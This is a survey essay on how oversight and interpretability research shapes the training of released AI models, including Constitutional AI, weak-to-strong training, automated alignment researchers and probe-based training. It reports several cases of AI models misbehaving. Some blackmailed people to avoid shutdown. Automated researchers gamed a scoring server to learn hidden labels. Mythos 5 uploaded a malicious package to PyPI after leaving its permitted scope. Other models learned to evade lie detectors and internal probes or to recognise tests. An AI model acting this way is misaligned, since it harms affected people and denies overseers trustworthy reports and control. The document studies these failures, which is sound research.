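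Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, and deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, are the two clear cases of oversight research being used to train released models. In both methods, a model judges answers by written rules, so developers need far fewer human ratings. Both deal mainly with answers that people could have judged themselves. Research on overseeing work that people cannot judge has had much less effect on released models.

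### Constitutional AI

RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested how far Anthropic could reduce human supervision. They replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles, and acknowledged that they had chosen these in a fairly ad hoc way.

Training began with a supervised stage:

1. A model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to draw out harmful behavior, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi.
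2. The model criticized its own answer according to one of the principles, then rewrote it. It could repeat this several times with principles drawn at random.
3. A pretrained model learned to imitate the final versions.

This shortened the reinforcement learning stage and gave it a better starting point. In that stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better followed a principle. Anthropic mixed these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it to train the policy.

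Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained entirely on human feedback. Part of this advantage may come from a change in the raters' instructions. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, but the researchers told the new raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The new raters therefore judged the older models by a standard those models had not been trained to meet.

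A written constitution is also easier to inspect and change than a large set of private ratings. Developers can rewrite a principle and have a model produce new labels, without hiring people to rate answers again. But Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision would work for more powerful systems only if the supervisor became more capable along with the model and stayed aligned. Their experiment did not test this condition, because people can usually tell whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. They also warned that automating decisions could obscure them.

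Claude's constitution now covers behavior that a rater cannot judge from one answer. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous cheema (2026), the constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

OpenAI's Superalignment team took a different approach to work that people cannot judge. Instead of improving the overseer, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a capable model could learn the right lesson from a poor overseer. They used a small model in place of the human:

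1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the best result it could achieve.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the model trained on correct labels 84%, the PGR is 12/24, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0%.

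A student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, probably also has information about whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to draw out that knowledge.

| Task | PGR from ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident predictions |
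| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels |

Rewarding confidence encouraged the student to keep its own prediction when it differed from the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, partly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language questions, but finding that point required the correct answers.

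The weak result on ChatGPT's data is the most important one for RLHF, which depends on a good reward model. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 10% would bring the student only to 62%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. Their test may have been too easy, because they measured the reward model's accuracy but never trained a policy against it, and a policy could have exploited the remaining errors.

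The study also tested part of Christiano's argument that developers could align increasingly capable models in small steps. In chess, using a series of intermediate models worked much better than going directly from the smallest to the largest. This helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on ChatGPT's data.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their experiment might be easier than supervising superhuman models. The student's pretraining text already contained examples of people doing the tasks well, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make it easier for the model to become the "human simulator" that researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge worried about. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, but the supervisors were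 small models, and a student has less reason to learn about their errors in pretraining than about human errors.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method the company had used on its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. RLHF and constitutional AI use rules to decide which answers to reward, but the model has to infer the rules from the results. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules:

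1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without using any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt, and the model reasons about them before answering.
3. A reward model that can see the rules filters the answers.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model therefore has to remember the rules.
5. The reward model then scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

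In OpenAI's example, a user sent an encoded message asking how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decoded the message, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. Nobody had to write or label an example of the right reasoning.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides its safety training. The results are stronger evidence that the method works in a product than that it works better than the alternatives.

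A model can follow rules about which requests to refuse and still be dishonest about its own work, so such rules cover only part of alignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike wrote that o1 had shown high rates of deception in evaluations and that o3 "lies a lot". He had moved to Anthropic by then, so he was describing a competitor's models, but he also criticized Anthropic's.

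### Automated alignment researchers

By 2026, models could do some oversight research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training. Each copy had its own computing environment and a vague suggestion about where to begin. The copies shared results on a forum and could submit predictions to a remote server, which returned a score for performance gap recovered (PGR).

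The supervisor and student were small open models from Alibaba's Qwen series, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. For comparison, two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
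|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method, chat task | 23% | – | – |
| Agents' best method | 97% | 94% | 47% |
| Agents' second-best method | – | 75% | Made results worse |

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods used contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The probe could be tracking either truth or falsehood, so the agent chose the interpretation that agreed more often with the weak supervisor. It then combined the probe with other techniques to reach a PGR of 93%.

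The 97% figure probably overstates the improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that unlimited submissions effectively let the agents tune their methods on the test set. The results for mathematics and code are more reliable because the agents developed the methods on other data.

The agents also cheated. An agent could learn the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and seeing whether its score rose. On code problems, agents wrote tests and ran the programs instead of using the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified these entries. No researcher had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to prevent cheating.

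When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was only 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 78%. The method estimated how likely each weak label was to be correct by combining the label with the student's own preference. On Anthropic's production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had tried only a simple way of measuring the preferences, so a better one might succeed.

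A second study came closer to production training. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had found ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. These methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on benchmarks. Researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

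The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples, so it was also far cheaper than Anthropic's usual procedure. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning, and production training has to address many problems that these benchmarks do not measure. The result shows that a weaker model can find useful training for a stronger one, but the method is still experimental and has not been used to train a released model.

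The study's human comparison is less informative. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, but they could not revise it after seeing results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The agents' advantage may therefore come more from being able to try many times than from having better ideas.

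### Leike's case for optimism

Leike was worried in early 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, deceived people or blackmailed them to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about the problem. By January 2026 he thought the memo had aged badly, and he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

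His main evidence came from automated behavioral audits. An auditing agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A judge model then scores the exchange. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May. Opus 4.5 improved on it in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

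Alignment researchers at Anthropic also changed the training of released models to reduce agentic misalignment, a failure in which a model might, for example, blackmail someone who plans to replace it. They added examples of good behavior, prompts for reinforcement learning and artificial data for the reward model. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of this failure fell to "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike concluded that simple interventions can be very effective.

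Models might do well in audits because they recognize that they are being tested. Leike thought this had only a minor effect on Anthropic's results. For Opus 4.5, researchers found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more aware of being evaluated. The final model was less aware and also less misaligned. If the model had been behaving well only for the audit, it should have looked more misaligned when it was less aware of being evaluated.

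Leike acknowledged that the audits are an imperfect measure. Anthropic also used them to decide what to fix, so it was partly optimizing for the measure it used to judge its progress. A drop in blackmail in familiar scenarios does not show how a model will behave in scenarios nobody has thought to test.

Scalable oversight had gone less well. Leike's researchers spent much of 2025 on hard, "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. They didn't know why, but their best guess was that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels, so methods that rely on reasoning could not show a benefit. The successes in production therefore came mostly from finding specific failures and training against them, not from a general method for judging work that people cannot judge themselves.

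### Evidence from later models

Later models give some support to Leike's optimism. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report released with a model). In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

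But progress was not steady. In June, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than an earlier Opus model in the automated audit, and described the risk from misalignment as low instead of very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating for risk of catastrophic harm at low. It also found that Opus 5.5, without the extra safeguards used in production, refused malicious agentic requests less often than the other models compared.

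A model that behaves better on average can still pose more risk. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure causes five times as much harm, the expected harm is 2.5 times as great.

Real incidents provide the strongest evidence against relying on audits. In September 2026, Anthropic analyzed four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept asserting that everything was simulated, despite considerable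 evidence to the contrary.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, still far above the zero Leike had reported for agentic misalignment.

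Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent posted malicious code on GitHub. In those tests, Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In all these cases, testers had turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards and asked the model to carry out an attack, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents it analyzed that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight.

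The incidents support one part of Leike's argument. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing its task. Targeted training helped once researchers had identified the problem, which the audits had failed to do.

Leike's view that awareness of evaluation has little effect is harder to maintain. According to cheema, tools that read the model's internal activations linked such awareness to an actual choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent predecessors. The choices may have been harmless, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for providing little evidence about whether the awareness made behavior better or worse. Leike's evidence about Opus 4.5 cannot settle that question for a newer model. Anthropic's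 *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Whether success depends on models people can still check

One objection to Leike's optimism is that these methods work because people can still check the models. Researchers can read transcripts, recognize blackmail and write better examples. They could not do this if a model's plans were too complicated to follow.

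Leike largely accepts the premise. He describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode" and the harder problem as unsolved. He replies that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence directly. Researchers could understand and check the model's work because it would be in their field and at their level. If people could eventually solve the harder problem, the model could too.

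This is a reasonable answer for research with a measurable result. The researchers caught agents cheating on weak-to-strong training because they could inspect the agents' methods and test them on new data. In the later study, Chen and colleagues also had each agent describe its method before seeing the results, and a second model compared the description with the code. Another check of roughly 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39.

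But Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks partly because errors on such tasks are easier to detect. They contrast these with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where flawed human judgment might let an automated researcher's mistakes through. Leike suggests making more of alignment research measurable, and filtering many ideas to make up for poor judgment about which ones to pursue. Under either suggestion, someone would still have to decide whether the measurements capture the right thing.

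A related problem, raised by a reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved*, is that copies of one model may make the same mistakes, whereas human scientists correct one another partly because their mistakes differ. Shared mistakes also limit majority voting in amplification. The reader added that research requires judgment throughout, in choices such as what to plot and which results to investigate, so people cannot rely on checking only a few steps.

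Human checking has also become less direct than Leike's reply suggests. By January 2026, Claude was doing most of his team's transcript reading. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. People could understand any one of those transcripts, but there were too many for them to read. Some of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

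Wen and colleagues expect that rewarding automated researchers only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. They also suggest training these systems to make their work understandable. That would help people check unfamiliar methods, though a clear explanation can still be wrong.

Of these experiments, the one in which Sonnet 5 improved Opus 4.8 is closest to the situation Leike wants to reach, since a weaker model did the work of aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had benchmark scores showing which of its attempts had succeeded. A harder version would hide the scores until the end, so Sonnet 5 would have to choose the best method by its own judgment, as it would for failures that nobody knows how to measure.

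## Interpretability in training and release decisions

Developers can use a model's internals to audit it after training, to choose its training data, or to reward it during training. Unlike an audit, a reward based on internals puts pressure on the model to evade detection. Critics fear that such rewards will spoil the independent check that made interpretability attractive.

### The search for a planted objective

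In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

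The experiment shows that access matters, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried prompts that might make the model reveal its hidden aim. The training data included documents describing the reward models' errors, and such documents might not exist for a hidden aim that arose by accident.

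In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of audit into a repeatable test. They planted 14 behaviors, such as secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

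| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best prompting tools beat every tool that read or changed activations. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, which had learned their behavior from written descriptions. Some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent ignored or misread. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

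*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success on planted behaviors may not transfer to natural ones. Results can also vary greatly with how researchers train the behavior into a model.

### Internal measurements in system cards

In September 2025, Anthropic made measurements of the model's internals a large part of its release testing for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader commenting on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* counted 65 pages on alignment, or 44% of the system card, including 26 on evidence from inside the model.

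Much of that evidence concerned the model's awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. Anthropic also found that internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. Because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, Anthropic suppressed these representations and repeated some of the behavioral tests, as described in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

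In some of the tests, Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved moderately more. This suggests that recognizing a test had improved its behavior, although some of the increase could come from disturbing the network. In the tests where its behavior did not change, the model might still have represented the test in a way the researchers had not suppressed.

Later system cards extended this work. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored features to investigate cases in which the model had deceived people by omission. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how researchers looked for unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Mythos and then suppressed it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations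 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that awareness of testing had so far affected behavior only modestly.

These measurements help developers decide how far to trust a model's behavioral tests before release. They are harder to use as a test on their own. For example, a feature for "avoiding suspicion" might be active because the model is hiding something or because it is processing text about someone who is.

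### Choosing training data

Persona vectors, which researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program introduced in 2025, can help developers choose data before training. Each vector represents a character trait, such as sycophancy, as a direction in the model's activations. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure needs only a description of the trait:

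1. A model writes instructions that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, and questions that should bring out the difference.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions.
3. Researchers average its activations over answers that show the trait and over answers that do not, then subtract:

v = average(h | trait) − average(h | no trait)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far new activations point along v. They can also change the model's behavior by replacing h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

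To screen data, developers compare the answers in a dataset with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. Suppose the model's own answers average 1.0 along the sycophancy vector and the dataset's answers average 2.5. Training on the dataset would probably make the model more sycophantic, so developers could remove the answers with the highest scores. They could also add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, so that the data pushes the network less in that direction.

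Anthropic removed a training dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers used internal measurements to estimate how much this awareness affected the model's behavior, but he does not say that these measurements found the dataset. Removing the dataset was probably safer than penalizing the model whenever it mentioned a test, which could have taught it to keep quiet about its awareness.

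Some unwanted traits cannot be traced to particular training examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines the open model OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper measures sycophancy by how often the model abandoned its answer to a factual question when a user objected. A model used to judge the training data classified less than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and more of these were worse answers than better ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that a probe had flagged reduced sycophancy only slightly.

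The likely cause was a difference between the two models that had written most of the answers. The stronger one wrote the better answers and was more than ten times as sycophantic as the weaker one. OLMo seems to have learned this difference from the pairs as a whole, even though almost no individual answer showed it.

Fel and colleagues therefore kept the data and changed what training could learn from it. They added a penalty to the training loss:

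penalty = λ · average of [(∇s(h) · v)(h · v)]²

where s is the strength of the model's preference for the better answer and v is the sycophancy direction. The first factor measures how much that preference would change if the activations moved along v, and the second measures how far they already point that way. The penalty makes it costly for the model to prefer an answer because of sycophancy. It kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving nearly all the improvement on other benchmarks, and it worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

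### Rewards from internal features

A probe can also supply a reward for work that is expensive to check. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false factual claims by Google's Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The model rereads each doubtful claim and decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
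3. Other probes score the withdrawal or correction by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, provided the response is also clear and relevant.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer of them. Another 35 came from the model writing more carefully after mid-answer corrections, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model achieved roughly half the total reduction when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections. The 58% therefore reflects the probes and corrections more than a change in the model.

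Calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web searches would have cost an estimated $344,064. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it did not become more accurate by saying less.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) used probes as the only signal for improving behavior. The method adjusted the network directly to lower the probes' scores and penalized drift from the original model. With the probes updated after every training step, the share of honest answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B under pressure to lie rose from 47% to 63–75%, depending on the type of probe.

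The same method made other models much less harmful, though not always in a useful way. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. The models almost never refused openly, and many of their responses to harmful requests were garbled. They had learned from the probes what to avoid, but not what a good response looked like.

### Whether training destroys the detector

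The objection to these methods, which some safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique", has four premises:

1. Developers need a check on a model's aims that training has not optimized.
2. Training against a detector rewards every change that lowers its score, including changes that leave the bad behavior intact.
3. Training will often find such a change more easily than it finds better behavior.
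4. A model that evades one detector may also evade others that depend on similar internal signals.

If all four hold, developers could end up with a model that is no better aligned and a check that no longer works. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* sums up the concern by saying that, as a rule, optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

Evasion has occurred in experiments. When Libon and colleagues kept their probes fixed, the probes' loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label training data. Truthful answers scored 1, detected lies scored −1, and undetected lies scored 2, on the assumption that ordinary raters would prefer the lie.

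If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. Telling the truth gets a higher reward whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model may learn to tell the lies that the detector tends to miss, for which t is much lower.

Some models that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time. The same kind of training produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or the penalty for drifting from the starting model was strong enough. Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. These results show that the outcome depends on choices developers can control, but the experiment deliberately rewarded undetected lies, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would produce them.

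Prasad and colleagues found no such evasion. Their probes judged corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. This probably differs from Libon and colleagues' result with fixed probes because Prasad and colleagues froze both the probe and the model whose activations it read, so the policy could raise its reward only by writing something different. Libon and colleagues froze only the probe, so training could directly change the activations it read.

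Fel and colleagues compared these approaches to reducing harmful answers. At the same level of usefulness, rewards from a frozen copy of the model made its answers less harmful than continuously updated probes did, and preserved detection better. Across their experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable if training did not calculate how to change the activations behind its score.

Researchers can often train a new probe even when the old one deteriorates. The table shows how often each probe ranked an example with the bad behavior above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

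| Training | Probe from before training | New probe fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More honesty, updated probes (Libon and colleagues) | – | 0.98–0.99 |
| Less harm, updated probes (Libon and colleagues) | – | 0.85–0.90 |
| Less sycophancy, penalty on internals (Fel and colleagues) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Less toxicity, one probe (Wehner and Fritz) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Less toxicity, text classifier only (Wehner and Fritz) | 0.87 | 0.77 |

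The toxicity results come from *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025). Surprisingly, training with a classifier that read only the model's text damaged detection more than training with a probe did. The study used a one-billion-parameter model and one training run per method, so the difference could be noise. If the difference is real, keeping interpretability out of training would not be enough to keep detectors working.

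Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a related problem without using a probe in training. They rewarded a model for some claims it had not proved, and in ten runs it stopped giving honest answers. A probe fitted beforehand still ranked true claims above false ones 92–99% of the time. But its scores had shifted, so an auditor using the original cutoff would have accepted 55–98% of the false claims.

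Researchers need labeled examples to recalibrate or replace a probe, and they have none for a hidden aim that nobody has discovered. The success of new probes is therefore good evidence only that developers can keep monitoring behavior they already recognize. These models were also small by current standards, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might eventually make evasion easier than learning the intended behavior.

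### Holding some detectors out of training

One proposed compromise is to use some interpretability tools for training and reserve others for testing. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, co-founder Tom McGrath argues that this division suits the amount of compute the tools need. Training runs its tools constantly, so they have to use little compute. A test before release can be slow and use a lot of compute, so developers could reserve models that describe activations in words, or agents that spend a long time investigating a network, for testing.

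Goodfire, whose researchers also ran the Prasad and Fel studies, wants to use interpretability to select what a model learns from each example. For example, if a model trains on math solutions written in pirate slang, developers might let it learn the math but not the slang. Blocking the internal direction for slang fails because the model learns to express the slang another way. Goodfire says other methods have avoided this problem in its experiments. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* accepts that Goodfire's approach differs from punishing a model for bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to prevent evasion.

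Holding some tools back from training works only if they fail for different reasons than the tools used in training. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive models. If their errors are independent, a model that has learned to evade the first still has a 90% chance of being caught by the second, but the second may offer almost no protection if both rely on the same signal. McGrath acknowledges that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He describes the whole proposal as hypothetical.

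In a simple test, Wehner and Fritz kept some probes out of training. The held-out probes still scored 0.94 after training against one probe, and 0.99 after training against ten. But the held-out probes were the same type as those used in training, fitted to different examples of the same behavior. In a harder test, researchers would plant a hidden objective in a model, train it against one kind of detector, and give it to auditors who had only another kind and did not know what they were looking for.

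## What counts as alignment work

Researchers use the word "alignment" in at least three ways:

- The intent definition: making models do what their users or developers want.
- The hard-problem definition: solving problems expected only in systems whose work people cannot judge.
- The measurement definition: making released models do measurably better on traits such as honesty and following written rules.

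A company can therefore report steady progress on alignment while its critics say the real problem is untouched, and both can be right.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to research from around 2016 on the dangers of very powerful future systems. That early usage is closest to the hard-problem definition. The 2022 InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) applied the word to an everyday problem, describing language models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users".

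Jha and colleagues argue that progress under one definition can be a setback under another. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable, but might also improve its understanding of its own situation, which would help a misaligned model evade oversight. They present this as a possibility to test experimentally.

### Four cases

| Case | Intent | Hard problem | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
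| Instruction-following update, such as InstructGPT | Yes | Only as groundwork | Yes, if test results improve |
| Sycophancy fix | Depends on whose intent counts | Partly | Yes |
| Paper on superposition in toy networks | No | Yes, if it helps reveal a model's aims | No |
| Debate experiment on mathematics | No | Yes, as a stand-in | Not yet |

An update that improves instruction following is the standard example of alignment work under the intent definition. By itself it does little for the hard problem, because people can usually tell whether a model has followed an instruction. It counts as work on that problem only as groundwork for debate and recursive reward modeling, which build on RLHF.

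Users' own ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter them, so fixing sycophancy shows that users and developers can want different things. Such a fix only partly addresses the hard problem, because a method that works on visible flattery may not work on errors people can't see.

The toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* had no users and no aims that could be misaligned. The paper counts as alignment work only if large models also use superposition, researchers can undo it, and undoing it reveals something about a model's aims.

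The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues is oversight research that used mathematics only as a test case. They want debate for tasks without an answer key, such as summarizing long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values. They measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers during training. The match got steadily worse without a critic and held up much longer with one.

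### Christiano's standard for RLHF research

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023, but he did not defend everything that improves RLHF. He rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and said that research needs an argument that it helps with an important failure. He was particularly interested in four kinds of work:

- Making failures extremely rare, or preventing them in situations that developers cannot include in training.
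- Getting more correct answers on tasks that people cannot easily judge and that have no other source of feedback.
- Fixing cases where a model seems to know something it doesn't say, or knows what people want and does something else.
- Creating small, controlled versions of failures that could one day be catastrophic.

The earliest RLHF experiments qualify by this standard. Christiano thought it was hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone had put the basic solutions into practice, and that warnings about speculative failures would persuade few people while obvious ones remained. An update today that only made a chatbot more pleasant to use would not qualify.

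A sycophancy fix meets the standard if user objections had been causing the model to abandon answers it could identify as correct. The debate experiment meets it because Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of training, which imitates a task with no other feedback. Christiano's list covers only work related to RLHF, so it can't be used to decide whether research on superposition counts as alignment work.

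A determined researcher can argue that almost any project is connected to an important failure, so the standard works only if other people examine these arguments and sometimes reject them.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI

Some safety researchers think RLHF did more harm than good because it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka made this argument in an online exchange with Christiano soon after ChatGPT's release.

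Habryka said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chatbot anyone could easily use, and because the public had not realized how good language models had become. People would have found out soon anyway, he said, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

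Their disagreement narrowed when Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. That made his $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total, which Christiano thought he could probably accept. They still disagreed about how much sooner the release would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

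| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner ChatGPT's release brings AGI | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
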